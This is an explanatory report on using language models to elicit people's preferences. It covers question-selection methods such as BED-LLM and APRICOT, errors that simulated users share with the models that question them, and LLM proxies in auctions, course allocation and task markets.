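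### Why the conversation alone is not enough

A simpler design would put the conversation in the prompt and ask the model what it now believes about the user. The researchers call these answers in-context beliefs and found two problems with them.

One problem is that the model ignores answers it has already received. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the mystery person was male and associated with civil rights, but its 15 suggestions included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. The filter removed both. Such contradictions became more common as the conversation got longer.

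The other fault is overconfidence. When the researchers drew 200 separate guesses at a celebrity after two answers, most were of a few very famous people, notably Vincent van Gogh, although a great many others would have fitted. Asking for a batch of guesses at once works better because the model can take its earlier guesses into account and is told to vary them. Giving the remaining candidates equal weight then discards the model's estimate of which is most likely.

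The prompt for the probability of an answer includes only the hypothesis and the question, not the conversation. Adding the conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, mostly by a few points.

### Results in 20 Questions

Each of the three subjects had 100 targets, and the model asking the questions never saw the list. A second copy of the same model knew the target and answered the questions. The table shows how often the questioner identified the target by the end. The last column is an average over six models and three subjects, calculated from the published results.

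| Method | Animals, GPT-4o | Average of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 93% | 70.7% |
| Most unpredictable answer (entropy only) | 88% | 57.6% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 55.4% |
| Answer first, then hypothesis | 70% | 42.2% |
| Model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 38.6% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | 62% | 39.5% |
| Prompting | 45% | 30.3% |
| BED-LLM with raw in-context beliefs, no filter | 25% | 26.8% |

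*BED-LLM* reports an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over prompting. The gains for the 18 combinations here average about 40 points, so the published figure presumably also covers games in which different models asked and answered.

The entropy-only rule achieves roughly two thirds of that gain, even though it picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict and ignores whether the answer would be informative. Most of the improvement therefore comes from writing down hypotheses, discarding the impossible ones and comparing questions against the rest. Without the discarding step (bottom row), the calculation did slightly worse on average than simply telling the model to ask a good question, because a question is of little use if it separates hypotheses that earlier answers have already ruled out.

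The calculation matters too. When the model saw the same candidate questions and chose by its own judgement, it did little better than prompting. (This version is quick to run, at 45 minutes for the set that took BED-LLM two and a half hours, so a designer with a tight budget might still consider it.)

### Results with film tastes

20 Questions is an easy case for this method because its questions, such as whether an axolotl lives in water, have factual answers. Preferences are less definite, and the film test was meant to reflect that.

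The researchers took 200 people's ratings from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. OpenAI's o3 turned each person's ratings into a paragraph describing what they liked, disliked and had mixed feelings about, without naming any films. A language model then played a user with that profile, which the questioner never saw. The questioner asked five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above". After every answer, it recommended ten films based on the conversation, replacing any that contradicted something the user had said. The model playing the user rated each film from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for how well it suited the profile. A method's score was the average rating across the ten films and the 200 users.

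BED-LLM's recommendations got the highest average rating with every combination of models. The entropy-only rule did no better overall than prompting. When the same model asked and answered, BED-LLM was ahead by the third question, but the methods differed less than they had in 20 Questions. Five questions leave little time for a lead to grow, and ten widely liked films will suit many profiles reasonably well. The recommendations also came from the conversation, not the surviving hypotheses, so the hypotheses could help only by improving the questions.

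The housing-costs question in the previous section illustrated the weakness of the entropy-only rule. *BED-LLM* gives the example of asking which ice cream someone prefers in order to learn about their taste in films. The full formula subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the profile is known. In 20 Questions there is less to subtract, because most sensible questions have a definite answer once you know the target. The entropy-only rule was the strongest alternative there.

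No human answered a question or rated a recommendation in either test. In the film test, people contributed only the original ratings, and everything else depended on o3's interpretation of them. The simulated user's tastes also fit in a paragraph, the same form in which the questioner writes its hypotheses, but a real person's tastes may not. The existing data would have allowed a partial check, in which o3 wrote each profile from half of a person's ratings and the questioner then predicted which films in the other half that person had liked.

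### If people answer less predictably than the model expects

The film result makes the predicted answers seem more important, because the term that kept BED-LLM from asking the ice-cream question comes directly from them. Suppose these predictions are wrong for people. In the previous section's telescope example, the program assumed that 90 per cent of science enthusiasts and 10 per cent of sports fans would read the article. The real figures might be 60 and 40 per cent, because people sometimes skip articles on subjects they like and read ones on subjects they don't.

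| | As the program predicts | As people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who say yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sports fans who say yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected gain (bits) | 0.531 | 0.029 |
| Chance of an enthusiast after one yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of an enthusiast after three (similar articles) | 0.999 | 0.77 |

The question provides about an eighteenth of the information the program calculated. The article on the physics of a tennis serve, with a gain of 0.147 bits, would have been a better choice if the program's predictions about it were right. The program also assigns far too high a probability to its conclusion, and repeating the same kind of question makes this worse. After three yeses, it gives almost no chance that the person is a sports fan, when the chance should still be nearly one in four.

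BED-LLM's filter makes the problem worse. The program gives a sports fan a 0.1 probability of saying yes, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so after a single yes it would reject that hypothesis and be certain that the reader is an enthusiast. The filter can easily reject the true hypothesis. If an enthusiast says no 40 per cent of the time, the correct description has only an 8 per cent chance of surviving five questions like this one ($0.6^5$). Even if the predictions were accurate and an enthusiast said no only 10 per cent of the time, it would have a 59 per cent chance ($0.9^5$). The threshold is also strict for films, where each question has five possible answers. If the model had no information, it would give each answer a probability of 0.2, so the filter rejects a profile after a single answer that the model considers less likely than chance.

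The models' predictions may err in this direction because, as earlier sections described, simulated people with the same description tend to give the same answer where real people vary. If a model is nearly certain how each profile would answer, the term that the full formula subtracts shrinks towards zero, leaving the entropy-only rule. BED-LLM would then lose the advantage it had in the film test.

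### APRICOT: weighing hypotheses instead of rejecting them

A program can avoid the hard cut-off by keeping every hypothesis and changing how much each one counts. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot starts with two demonstrations of someone putting food away, and these usually fit several rules. If the apples went on the top shelf both times, the rule might be about fruit, apples, or keeping similar things together.

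A language model proposes five candidate preferences in ordinary language, all consistent with the demonstrations, and each starts with a probability of one fifth. The model then writes two yes-or-no questions for every pair of candidates, 20 in all, usually about some detail on which the two differ. To estimate how a user would answer, a model pretends to be a person who holds candidate preference $\theta_i$ and answers question $q$. If $s_{\text{yes}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$ are the scores it gives to the two replies, then

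$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}})}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with "yes" and "no" in place of two options. The program asks the question with the highest expected gain, then multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of the user's answer under that candidate. If two of five equally probable candidates make a yes 90 per cent likely and the other three make it 10 per cent likely, a yes raises the first two to about 43 per cent each and lowers the others to about 5 per cent each. A later answer can still raise the probability of one of those three again.

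Wang and colleagues also added a rule for when to stop asking questions. For each candidate preference, the program makes a plan for where to put the groceries. It stops once it has a plan that does nearly as well as the best alternative on average, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. If a plan fully satisfies four of five equally likely candidates but violates the fifth in 35 per cent of the placements, the average loss is 7 per cent, which is the limit they set. The robot doesn't need to know whether the preference covers all fruit or only apples if apples are the only fruit to put away.

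The researchers generated 100 test cases with known preferences, and a language model played the user.

| Method | Correct preference |
|---|---|
| No questions | 35% |
| One prompt runs the whole conversation | 39% |
| Same five candidates, model chooses the questions | 43% |
| APRICOT | 58% |

APRICOT asked 2.15 questions on average, 72 per cent fewer than the single prompt and 46 per cent fewer than the version in which a model chose the questions. Choosing questions by calculation therefore helped here, as it did in 20 Questions.

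In 11 of the 42 failed cases, none of the five candidates matched the true preference, so no question could have identified it. Another 15 failed because a model answered a question wrongly, six times when the program was estimating how a user would answer and nine times when the model playing the user contradicted its instructions. Eight more failed because of disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato counts as a fruit. Wang and colleagues also found that changing the stopping rule so that the program asked more questions could lower accuracy on the more complex preferences, which they attribute to wrong answers.

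APRICOT writes its candidate preferences and questions, and estimates all the likelihoods, before the conversation starts. This takes about ten minutes, but APRICOT can then choose each question almost instantly. However, it can't add a candidate when the answers suggest that all five are wrong, whereas BED-LLM writes new ones each round. *CA-BED* keeps graded beliefs to allow for ambiguous answers, and plans several questions ahead.

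### Testing with a different model as the user

The BED-LLM paper addresses the objection that a model may predict its own answers better than a person's. It acknowledges that real users will answer differently from what the questioner's model predicts, and it reports a second set of tests in which one model asked the questions and predicted the answers, while a different model answered.

BED-LLM kept its advantage in these tests. In the film test, its lead was clearest when the questioning and answering models came from different families. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B asked and GPT-4o-mini answered, the prompted questioner's recommendations got worse, while those of BED-LLM and the entropy-only rule did not.

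These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the method works only when the same model asks and answers the questions. They also suggest that the method can tolerate some error in the predicted answers. How well the results generalize to people depends on whether two models differ from each other in the way that both differ from people.

The issue hardly arises in 20 Questions. Two models agree that an axolotl lives in water because it does, and a person who knew the animal would say the same. No such fact settles questions of taste. Models may agree about what a science-fiction fan would choose because they learned from similar text containing the same stereotypes, in which case changing the answering model would not correct the error.

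### Errors that models share

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much of this error models have in common. He had six models answer 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries, then compared the share of simulated people who gave each answer with the real share. The six models came from four families and included versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large, which were also used in the BED-LLM tests.

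He split each model's error into a part that all six shared and a part specific to that model. The shared part accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the errors. Comparing the models with one another can't detect the shared part, because if all six overstate support for a policy by 20 points, they still agree perfectly. Collecting more answers from each model doesn't help either, because it only makes the wrong figure more precise.

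Human data did reduce the shared error. About two thirds of that error was the same in every country, so Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the average error on each answer, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting corrections estimated for other questions made the predictions worse, so the improvement came from information about the particular question. The amount of disagreement among the models did not change, because every model got the same correction.

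Another of Zerhoudi's findings gives some reason to trust the BED-LLM results. The models were more accurate about differences between two countries than about either country alone, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. The BED-LLM tests also measure a difference, between two ways of asking questions, so the simulated user's faults may cancel out there too. Zerhoudi notes that this would work in interactive tests only if the bias is about the same for every system, which would still need to be checked.

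Tests with simulated users can be misleading when they compare question methods. BED-LLM picks questions that look informative according to its own predictions. If the simulated user shares the errors in those predictions, the test will favour the questions chosen because of those errors. The example of the two readers shows how this could reverse a result. Suppose that the questioner and the simulated user both put the telescope answers at 0.9 and 0.1, while people's are 0.6 and 0.4, and that their probabilities for the tennis article match people's. One method asks about the telescope because its calculated gain is higher, and a simpler method happens to ask about tennis. Each then guesses the more likely type of reader.

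| Who answers | Right after the telescope question | Right after the tennis question |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90% | 70% |
| A different model (0.85 and 0.15) | 85% | 70% |
| People | 60% | 70% |

The first method loses when people answer the questions. When a different model answers them, its score drops five points but it stays well ahead, which would look like evidence of robustness. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the film test went wrong in this way, but a test with two models couldn't have revealed such a failure.

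Zerhoudi's data are survey answers grouped by country, not one person's replies in a conversation, so the 58 per cent may not carry over to film preferences. His only analysis of interactive data was exploratory. It compared simulated users with real ones in conversations that tried to persuade them to give to charity, and every simulator overstated how willing people were to engage. Changing the model won't expose errors that all point the same way. GPT-4o's rankings of chatbots also agreed only weakly with those of the individuals it was simulating, which is another reason for caution.

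### How to test a question method on people

A first test can be done cheaply with a survey that people have already completed, because it needs no new participants. The program picks questions from the survey instead of writing new ones, and sees a person's real answer after each pick. After five questions, it predicts the same person's answers to a separate set of questions that it wasn't allowed to ask. This shows whether the choice of questions helps when the answers come from people. It doesn't test questions that a model writes itself, which may be clearer or more confusing than the survey's.

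For that, the designer needs new participants. A reasonable study would go as follows:

1. Fix the models, prompts, number of questions and analysis before collecting any answers. Zerhoudi recommends the same for simulated surveys, because a method that someone has adjusted to fit past data may not work on new data.
2. Assign people at random to the full method, the entropy-only rule, plain prompting, or a random choice from the full method's own candidate questions. The last group shows whether calculating the gain adds anything to having good candidates.
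3. Let people choose "none of the above" and, separately, "no preference". If they use the first one often, the written answers are missing what people want to say.
4. Score every method on the participants' own choices among options that no question mentioned. If the product makes recommendations, show each person a shuffled mixture from several methods without saying which is which.
5. Put a few of the questions to people again later, to see how consistent they are.

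The program should also save the probability it gave to each answer before asking, because comparing those probabilities with the real answers can reveal an error like the one in the telescope example. The first question can't reveal it. With equal numbers of enthusiasts and sports fans, half of all readers will say yes whether the true probabilities for the two groups are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4, so the overall prediction will be right either way. The second question can reveal the error. Among readers who said yes to the telescope article, a program that assumes 0.9 and 0.1 predicts that 82 per cent will say yes to another like it, but if the true figures are 0.6 and 0.4, only 52 per cent will.

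If the predictions turn out too confident, a designer can correct them by multiplying the log-odds of every predicted answer by the same factor below 1, chosen to fit the pilot data. In the telescope example, a factor of about 0.18 turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.1 into 0.4. This makes every prediction less confident but never moves one past even odds, so it can't fix a profile for which the model gives the less likely answer the higher probability. Zerhoudi subtracted a separate error for each question, but that won't work here because the program writes new questions for every user and has no earlier answers to them. The designer should then test the corrected version on people who weren't in the pilot.

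The groups need to be fairly large. With 40 people per method, about as many as in the study of OPEN, the usual rule of thumb gives a researcher a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many people. Showing everyone recommendations from several methods reduces the number of people needed, because each person serves as their own comparison, but answering five questions from one method can affect how someone answers five from the next.

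## Letting a model answer for a person in auctions and allocations

Even well-chosen questions take time to answer, and a mechanism (a set of rules, such as an auction, that turns preferences into an outcome) may need hundreds of answers from each person. A proxy is a language model that answers for a person based on something they have said or written. This approach falls between asking people every question and simulating them from a profile.

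Huang and colleagues tried letting a model answer for simulated bidders in auctions, and *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* did the same for simulated students choosing courses. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, used real people's written descriptions of the paid online tasks they like.

| Setting | What the person supplies | What the model supplies | Who took part |
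|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | Answers to a few questions, one of them open-ended | An estimated value for every other bundle | 27 simulated bidders |
| Courses | A form and one paragraph | Answers to about 300 comparisons of schedules | Simulated students |
| Paid tasks | A short description of likes and dislikes, and a favourite task | A utility for each of 50 tasks | 781 real people |

### Value queries and demand queries

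To answer a value query, a bidder says how much a given bundle of items is worth to her. To answer a demand query, she says which bundle she would buy at given prices. Suppose Nadia is bidding for a camera, a lens and a tripod. The lens fits the camera, so those two are worth more together than apart.

| Bundle | Value to Nadia | Price | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 60 | 70 | −10 |
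| Lens | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Tripod | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Camera and lens | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| Camera and tripod | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Lens and tripod | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| All three | 180 | 150 | 30 |

If a value query names the camera and lens, Nadia answers 150. In Huang and colleagues' auctions, a demand query also proposes a bundle, and the bidder either accepts it or names one she would prefer. If the query proposes only the tripod at these prices, Nadia says she would rather have all three items. A proxy that just added up her values for single items would have accepted the tripod, because the camera and the lens each cost more than she would pay for that item alone.

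The proxy sends the auctioneer an XOR bid, which is a list of bundles and their values, of which at most one bundle can win. The auctioneer assigns any bundle the value of the highest-valued listed bundle it contains. If Nadia's bid lists only the camera, at 60, the auctioneer also values the camera and lens together at 60.

### How the auction uses the answers

The auctioneer's program works in rounds:

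1. It collects a bid from every proxy and finds the allocation with the highest total value according to those bids. It sets each person's price for a bundle at whatever her own bid says the bundle is worth.
2. It asks every proxy whether its person is satisfied with her bundle at those prices.
3. If anyone is dissatisfied, her proxy updates its bid and the program starts again.

These prices reveal values that are missing from a bid. If Nadia's bid lists only the camera, the camera and lens together would cost her 60, which is 90 less than they are worth to her. She therefore objects unless she gets a bundle that gains her at least as much. If everyone answers truthfully and cares only about value minus price, and each new bid adds information, the auction ends with the best possible allocation.

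Huang and colleagues compared three designs that used GPT-4o mini with a baseline, a classical proxy that used no language model. Once the bidder names a bundle she wants, the classical proxy removes the items one at a time and asks her for the value of what is left, to find out which items matter. They ran nine auctions, each with three bidders and six items such as tablets, jams or scooters, and measured the total value the bidders received as a share of the highest total possible.

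| Proxy | Interactions per bidder to reach 75% |
|---|---|
| Classical rules | About 10 |
| Model chooses which query to ask | About 10 |
| Model also estimates the value of bundles it hasn't asked about | 4 |
| Same, with one open-ended question at the start | 2 |

The auction went faster because the model guessed the values of bundles the bidder hadn't mentioned. Asking an open-ended question improved those guesses, while letting the model choose the queries didn't speed up the auction. But GPT-4o mini also simulated the bidders, which probably made their values much easier to guess than a human bidder's.

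Wrong guesses matter most when they are too high, because a bidder's price depends on her own bid. If the proxy put the camera and lens at 170, Nadia could pay more than the 150 they are worth to her. So Huang and colleagues multiplied every guessed value by 0.75, which turns 170 into 127.50. A discounted guess is too high only if the original was more than a third above the true value. They did not discount values the bidder had stated herself.

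They also built a hybrid that relies on guesses for the first ten rounds, then goes back to the classical questions and shrinks the remaining guesses by 5 per cent a round. The hybrid was well ahead of the classical proxy early on and still reached the best allocation in the end. However, the classical proxy needed about ten fewer steps to learn a bidder's values exactly.

### When two models agree about a bidder

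A model wrote a description of each bidder in these auctions. It invented an occasion and some tastes, revised the text to make it consistent, and added dollar values for particular bundles and a procedure for valuing the others. To check the simulation, Huang and colleagues had other models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, value bundles from the same descriptions. The values were broadly similar to GPT-4o mini's. Huang and colleagues argue that this agreement shows that the descriptions define the bidders' preferences robustly, because different companies developed the models independently. They also added items to a bundle one by one and then removed them, asking for the value ten times at each step. The values rose and fell as expected, and the ten answers at each step varied little.

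The experiment needs this consistency because if the same description produced different values each time, there would be no fixed best allocation to compare the results with. But agreement between models doesn't show that either is accurate about a person, and these descriptions don't describe real people. If a real photographer writes that she would pay 150 dollars for the camera and lens but would stop at 110 in the auction, two models given her description will both value the bundle at 150. Huang and colleagues' descriptions also included instructions for valuing unlisted bundles, so the check partly tested whether two models could follow the same instructions. A real bidder's description would leave much more for the models to infer, and because models often share biases, they could make the same mistakes.

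Disagreement between models would be more useful to a designer. If two models read the same real person's description, and one values the camera and lens at 90 while the other values them at 150, the description probably doesn't contain enough information and the proxy should ask the person. Testing accuracy would require people who both write a description and state their own values. Huang and colleagues leave experiments with human bidders to future work.

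### One paragraph in place of three hundred comparisons

Some business schools, including Wharton and Columbia, assign courses with a system called Course Match. Each student enters a value for every course on a form, plus adjustments for pairs that go well or badly together. The program gives all students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, then looks for prices at which everyone gets the best schedule they can afford and no course is badly over- or under-filled. When Budish and Kessler tested it in a laboratory, before Wharton adopted it, students made little use of the adjustments and sometimes seemed to make mistakes on the form.

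*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* keeps the form and adds a paragraph in the student's own words. It might say that she wants her classes close together to free up a day, or that two courses cover the same ground. The method then works like this:

1. A neural network makes a first estimate of the student's values from the form.
2. The program draws two versions of her values that are both plausible given what the network doesn't yet know, and finds the best schedule under each.
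3. A language model reads her paragraph and chooses between the two schedules. A template makes it list the courses, the preferences they match, and any that complement or duplicate each other before it answers.
4. The network learns from the answer, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 about 300 times.

The simulated students got schedules worth 19.3 per cent more to them than those from the form alone. They were better off in 74 per cent of runs and worse off in the rest. In the same simulation, an earlier system in which students answer 20 comparisons themselves raised the value of their schedules by 14.2 per cent. The margin of error on the 19.3 per cent is about 6.5 points, so the two systems may be equally good, but writing a paragraph is probably less work than answering 20 comparisons.

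The model chose the schedule the student would have preferred only about 72 per cent of the time, which means roughly 84 wrong answers out of 300. Without the template its accuracy was about 60 per cent, and the gain in value was no longer significant. The training method also had to allow for errors. If the network gave probability $p$ to the answer it received, the usual penalty is $-\ln p$, which has no upper limit, so a few wrong answers can distort the estimate badly. The researchers used a penalty of the form

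$$\frac{1 - p^{q}}{q}$$

instead, with $q$ between 0 and 1. If $q$ is 0.7, for example, an answer that the network thought had a 1 per cent chance costs 1.4, compared with 4.6 under the usual penalty. With the usual penalty the gain was 8.3 per cent, less than half as much.

To see how accurate a proxy needs to be, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that answered correctly a fixed share of the time.

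| Share of correct answers | Change in schedule value, compared with the form alone |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

The researchers prove that the student's true values minimise the training penalty whenever the proxy is right more than half the time. The bottom row shows that this doesn't protect the student in practice, because 300 answers that are barely better than chance did more harm than good. The top row is also revealing. A program with 70 per cent accuracy gained 26.5 per cent, while the real language model gained 19.3 per cent with slightly higher accuracy. One likely reason is that the program's errors were independent, whereas a model that misreads a preference will repeat the mistake in every comparison that depends on it. (The difference is only a little larger than the margin of error would explain.)

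The choice of comparisons also mattered. Comparing random pairs gained 9.9 per cent and choosing the most informative comparison gained 10.5, so selecting for information alone was barely better than choosing at random. Step 2 nearly doubled the gain, probably because it concentrates on schedules that might be the student's best.

These results probably overstate how much the proxy helps. Another language model wrote each paragraph from a complete list of the student's simulated values, so it knew every preference that mattered. To isolate the learning problem, the researchers also gave every course unlimited places, so students did not compete for seats. The gain also depends on how badly students fill in the form. When the researchers halved the settings that control those mistakes, the gain fell to 3.9 per cent and was not statistically significant.

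### Real descriptions of real tastes

Rusak and colleagues recruited 781 people who do paid tasks on Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person wrote guidance, including what to avoid, for a friend who would pick tasks for them. They then ranked 50 tasks, which varied in pay, length and content, and chose one to apply for, knowing that others might want it too.

Their rankings show why a designer might want a proxy. The tasks started in random order, and fully sorting a random list of 50 takes at least 39 moves on average. The lists people submitted were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people had put a few favourites at the top and left much of the rest where it was. MBA students also left their lists partly unsorted when they ranked 31 company projects, even though the ranking determined what they would work on all semester. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*,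 a Strange Loop Canon essay on markets in which models act for people, describes newer work by the same three researchers. In that work, people ranked lists of 10 to 100 options, and their effort levelled off as the lists grew.

The written descriptions contained information a ranking might miss. One person wanted to avoid anything about animals because an earlier task had shown upsetting material without warning. That preference applies to any future task, including ones that weren't on the list.

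The researchers used the gamble method from the first section to turn the text into utilities. They took the person's top-ranked task as the best outcome and had a language model pick the worst task based on the description. The model then estimated the break-even gamble between those two for every other task, which gave each task a utility between 0 and 1.

The researchers then simulated three ways of assigning one task to each person:

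- In random serial dictatorship, people take turns in a random order, and each gets the highest-ranked task that is still available. This used people's own rankings.
- In the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, everyone has the same budget of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting particular tasks, at prices that balance supply and demand. A lottery then assigns the tasks with those chances. This used the model's utilities.
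- In the job-application game, each person applies for one task. If several apply for the same one, a random draw decides who gets it and the others get nothing. This used the single task each person had chosen.

The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism needs utilities because it accounts for how much people care. For example, three workers might all rank task A first, B second and C last, but only the third would much mind getting B instead of A.

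| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Average under serial dictatorship | Average under Hylland–Zeckhauser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first two workers | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Third worker | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Serial dictatorship gives everyone a one-third chance of each task. Under Hylland–Zeckhauser, the third worker spends her whole budget on A and has a 63 per cent chance of getting it. The other two mostly buy chances of B, which is cheaper and nearly as good for them. The third worker is better off than under serial dictatorship, and the other two are no worse off.

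### What people chose two days later

The researchers simulated two markets for each participant, one with the 49 people whose rankings were most similar to theirs and one with the 49 whose rankings were least similar. Two days later, 704 participants came back. Each saw the tasks that the three mechanisms had assigned them in one of the two markets, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they liked best.

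When competition was light, about 45 per cent chose the task from the application game and about 35 per cent the one from serial dictatorship. The game's popularity isn't surprising, since it only assigned people tasks they had applied for. When competition was heavy, the task from serial dictatorship was chosen most often, the game's share fell to around 30 per cent, and Hylland–Zeckhauser's rose substantially.

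Rusak and colleagues conclude that when competition is heavy, people prefer matches based on the model's utilities to simpler alternatives. That overstates the result, because the most popular mechanism was serial dictatorship, which is simpler and used people's own rankings. Hylland–Zeckhauser always used the model's utilities and serial dictatorship always used human rankings, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the mechanism and how much from how the model interpreted the text. Running serial dictatorship on the rankings implied by the model's utilities would have helped separate the two effects.

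In the simulations, Hylland–Zeckhauser did much better than the other two mechanisms in crowded markets, as measured by the model's utilities. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly circular, because the same utilities decided the assignments. They reply that the model agreed closely with people's top-ranked tasks, but they had told it which task each person ranked first. Better evidence comes from the rest of the list, where the model's ranking was much closer to the person's than chance would produce. It was closer still for people who had put more effort into ranking, with a correlation of −0.38 between the number of moves they made and the distance between the two rankings. The researchers take this to mean that careless human rankings make the model look worse than it is. That is plausible, though people who rank carefully may also write better descriptions. (Horton co-founded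 a company that uses generative AI for research, and Manning has a financial interest in it.)

### Missing details and invented numbers

A real description leaves things out, and a proxy can't distinguish what a person doesn't care about from what they forgot to mention. Li and colleagues designed GATE, described earlier, because people find it hard to put vague preferences into words and think through unusual cases. If Nadia doesn't mention that she already owns a lens, a proxy will probably bid too much for the pair. A model can also fill gaps with a default rule for comparing bundles that may not match the person's own.

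An open-ended question, like the one in the auctions, lets people add what they forgot. It isn't clear how much follow-up questions help. In the simulated marketplace that Strange Loop Canon describes, most of the benefit came from having a model read the customers' free text, and further conversation added little. But every customer there had fixed weights on six attributes, while a real customer might remember something important only when asked.

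Even a complete description rarely contains exact numbers. Rusak and colleagues give the example of someone who loves crisp, tart fruit and dislikes pits. A model can reasonably rank an apple above a banana and a banana above a cherry, but if it gives the banana a utility of 0.4, nothing in the text rules out 0.2 or 0.7. The exact figure can change the outcome. In the example of the three workers, if the model wrongly gave the third worker a utility of 0.9 for task B, the mechanism would treat all three identically. She would again have a one-third chance of each task and an average utility of 0.37.

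The course system partly avoids this problem because its language model only has to pick the better schedule, while the network estimates the amounts from the form and the comparisons. The language model was still less reliable when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs. The problem hardly arose in the auctions because the descriptions of the bidders already included dollar values.

### Errors that the mechanism makes worse

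A mechanism selects the bundle with the highest estimated value, which favors overestimates over underestimates. When there are many bundles, the selected one is often one the model has overrated, so the errors in the final result can be worse than the average error suggests. Discounting the model's estimates helps, and so does asking the person about the bundle she is about to receive.

Strange Loop Canon describes a theoretical paper by Annie Liang about finding a match through AI representations of people. In it, if personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person works better than searching infinitely many AI representations, because their errors outweigh the benefit of more choice.

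A designer can measure a proxy's accuracy by having people answer a sample of the comparisons themselves. With 20 answers from one student, the designer could estimate accuracy for that student only to within about 20 percentage points, which is too rough to distinguish a useful proxy from a harmful one. With 20 answers from each of 50 students, the designer could estimate average accuracy to within about 3 points, although the proxy could still serve some students badly even if the average were high.

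Problems can also arise when everyone has a proxy. In Strange Loop Canon's simulation, customers' agents sent so many messages that the share receiving a reply fell from 48 to 2 per cent, and the net benefit to participants fell by 88 per cent. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect easier elicitation of preferences to make more market designs feasible, but they think the overall effect on welfare needs further evidence.

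People might also misdescribe their preferences to get a better result. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders are truthful with their proxies, and note that a profitable lie in free text is hard even to define, which may discourage people from lying. The proxies may also behave strategically. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests that publishing clear explanations of a mechanism could make models more likely to act as its designer intended.

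### Losing the chance to decide

When a proxy answers questions for a person, she may lose a chance to work out what she wants. If Nadia has to say whether she would pay 130 for the camera and lens, she may realise that she would hardly use them, or that she wants them more than she thought. With a proxy, she might not consider the price until she has won. Saracay (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argues that AI agents should help people construct their preferences as well as eliciting them.

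This also affects how we should judge a proxy, because one that perfectly predicts what Nadia would have said before the auction could still get her a bundle she would have turned down after thinking about it. None of the three studies measured this, and the two with simulated people couldn't have, because the simulated people's preferences were fixed from the start.

One remedy is for the proxy to handle the easy comparisons and leave the person those that are close, high-stakes, or not covered by her description. It could also show her the proposed result before it becomes binding, along with one or two alternatives. The final stage of Rusak and colleagues' experiment worked much like this. Participants chose among three tasks, which is far less work than ranking 50. But a short list only helps if the proxy includes a good option, and the person won't see the options it left out.

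## Recognising questions that the stated preferences do not answer

A proxy will sometimes face a question that the person's description doesn't answer. It can ask the person, report that the answer isn't known, or make an assumption, but it has to recognise that the answer is missing before it can choose between these. A short program can check whether an answer follows from the stated preferences, so it can supply the correct answers for a test.

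### When an answer follows

Suppose someone has made three comparisons among four options: $a \succ b$, $b \succ c$ and $a \succ d$. If her preferences are transitive and she has no ties, three complete rankings fit what she has said:

- $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$
- $a \succ b \succ d \succ c$
- $a \succ d \succ b \succ c$

All three rankings put $a$ above $c$, so "a over c" follows. One puts $c$ above $d$ and the other two put $d$ above $c$, so neither order of $c$ and $d$ follows. The two-to-one count doesn't show that she probably prefers $d$ to $c$, because it reflects only how many places there are to insert $d$, and she has told us nothing about where it goes.

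Listing the rankings soon becomes impractical. A quicker test is to look for a chain of stated preferences from one option to the other, as $a \succ b \succ c$ leads from $a$ to $c$. One chain is enough to determine the comparison. To show that a comparison is undetermined, a program has to follow every path from both options and find that none connects them, so stopping the search early can make a determined comparison look undetermined.

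Whether someone's stated preferences answer a question can also depend on what we assume about preferences in general. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods in which one option is "necessarily preferred" to another if it ranks higher in every model of the person's preferences that fits her statements. In their example, options have scores on three criteria, and we know only that she prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If we assume that a criterion on which two options score the same never affects the comparison, we can infer that she also prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). We can't infer this without the assumption, and even with it we can't tell how she would compare (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2).

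### From ranked items to bundles

A complete ranking of single items can leave questions about bundles unanswered. Suppose a person ranks four items $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$ and can have either $a$ and $d$ or $b$ and $c$. Both sets of utilities below fit her ranking.

| Utilities of a, b, c and d | Total for a and d | Total for b and c |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 7, 1 | 11 | 15 |
| 10, 4, 3, 1 | 11 | 7 |

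She prefers $\{a, d\}$ if the gap between $a$ and $b$ is larger than the gap between $c$ and $d$, and $\{b, c\}$ if it is smaller. A ranking doesn't show the size of either gap.

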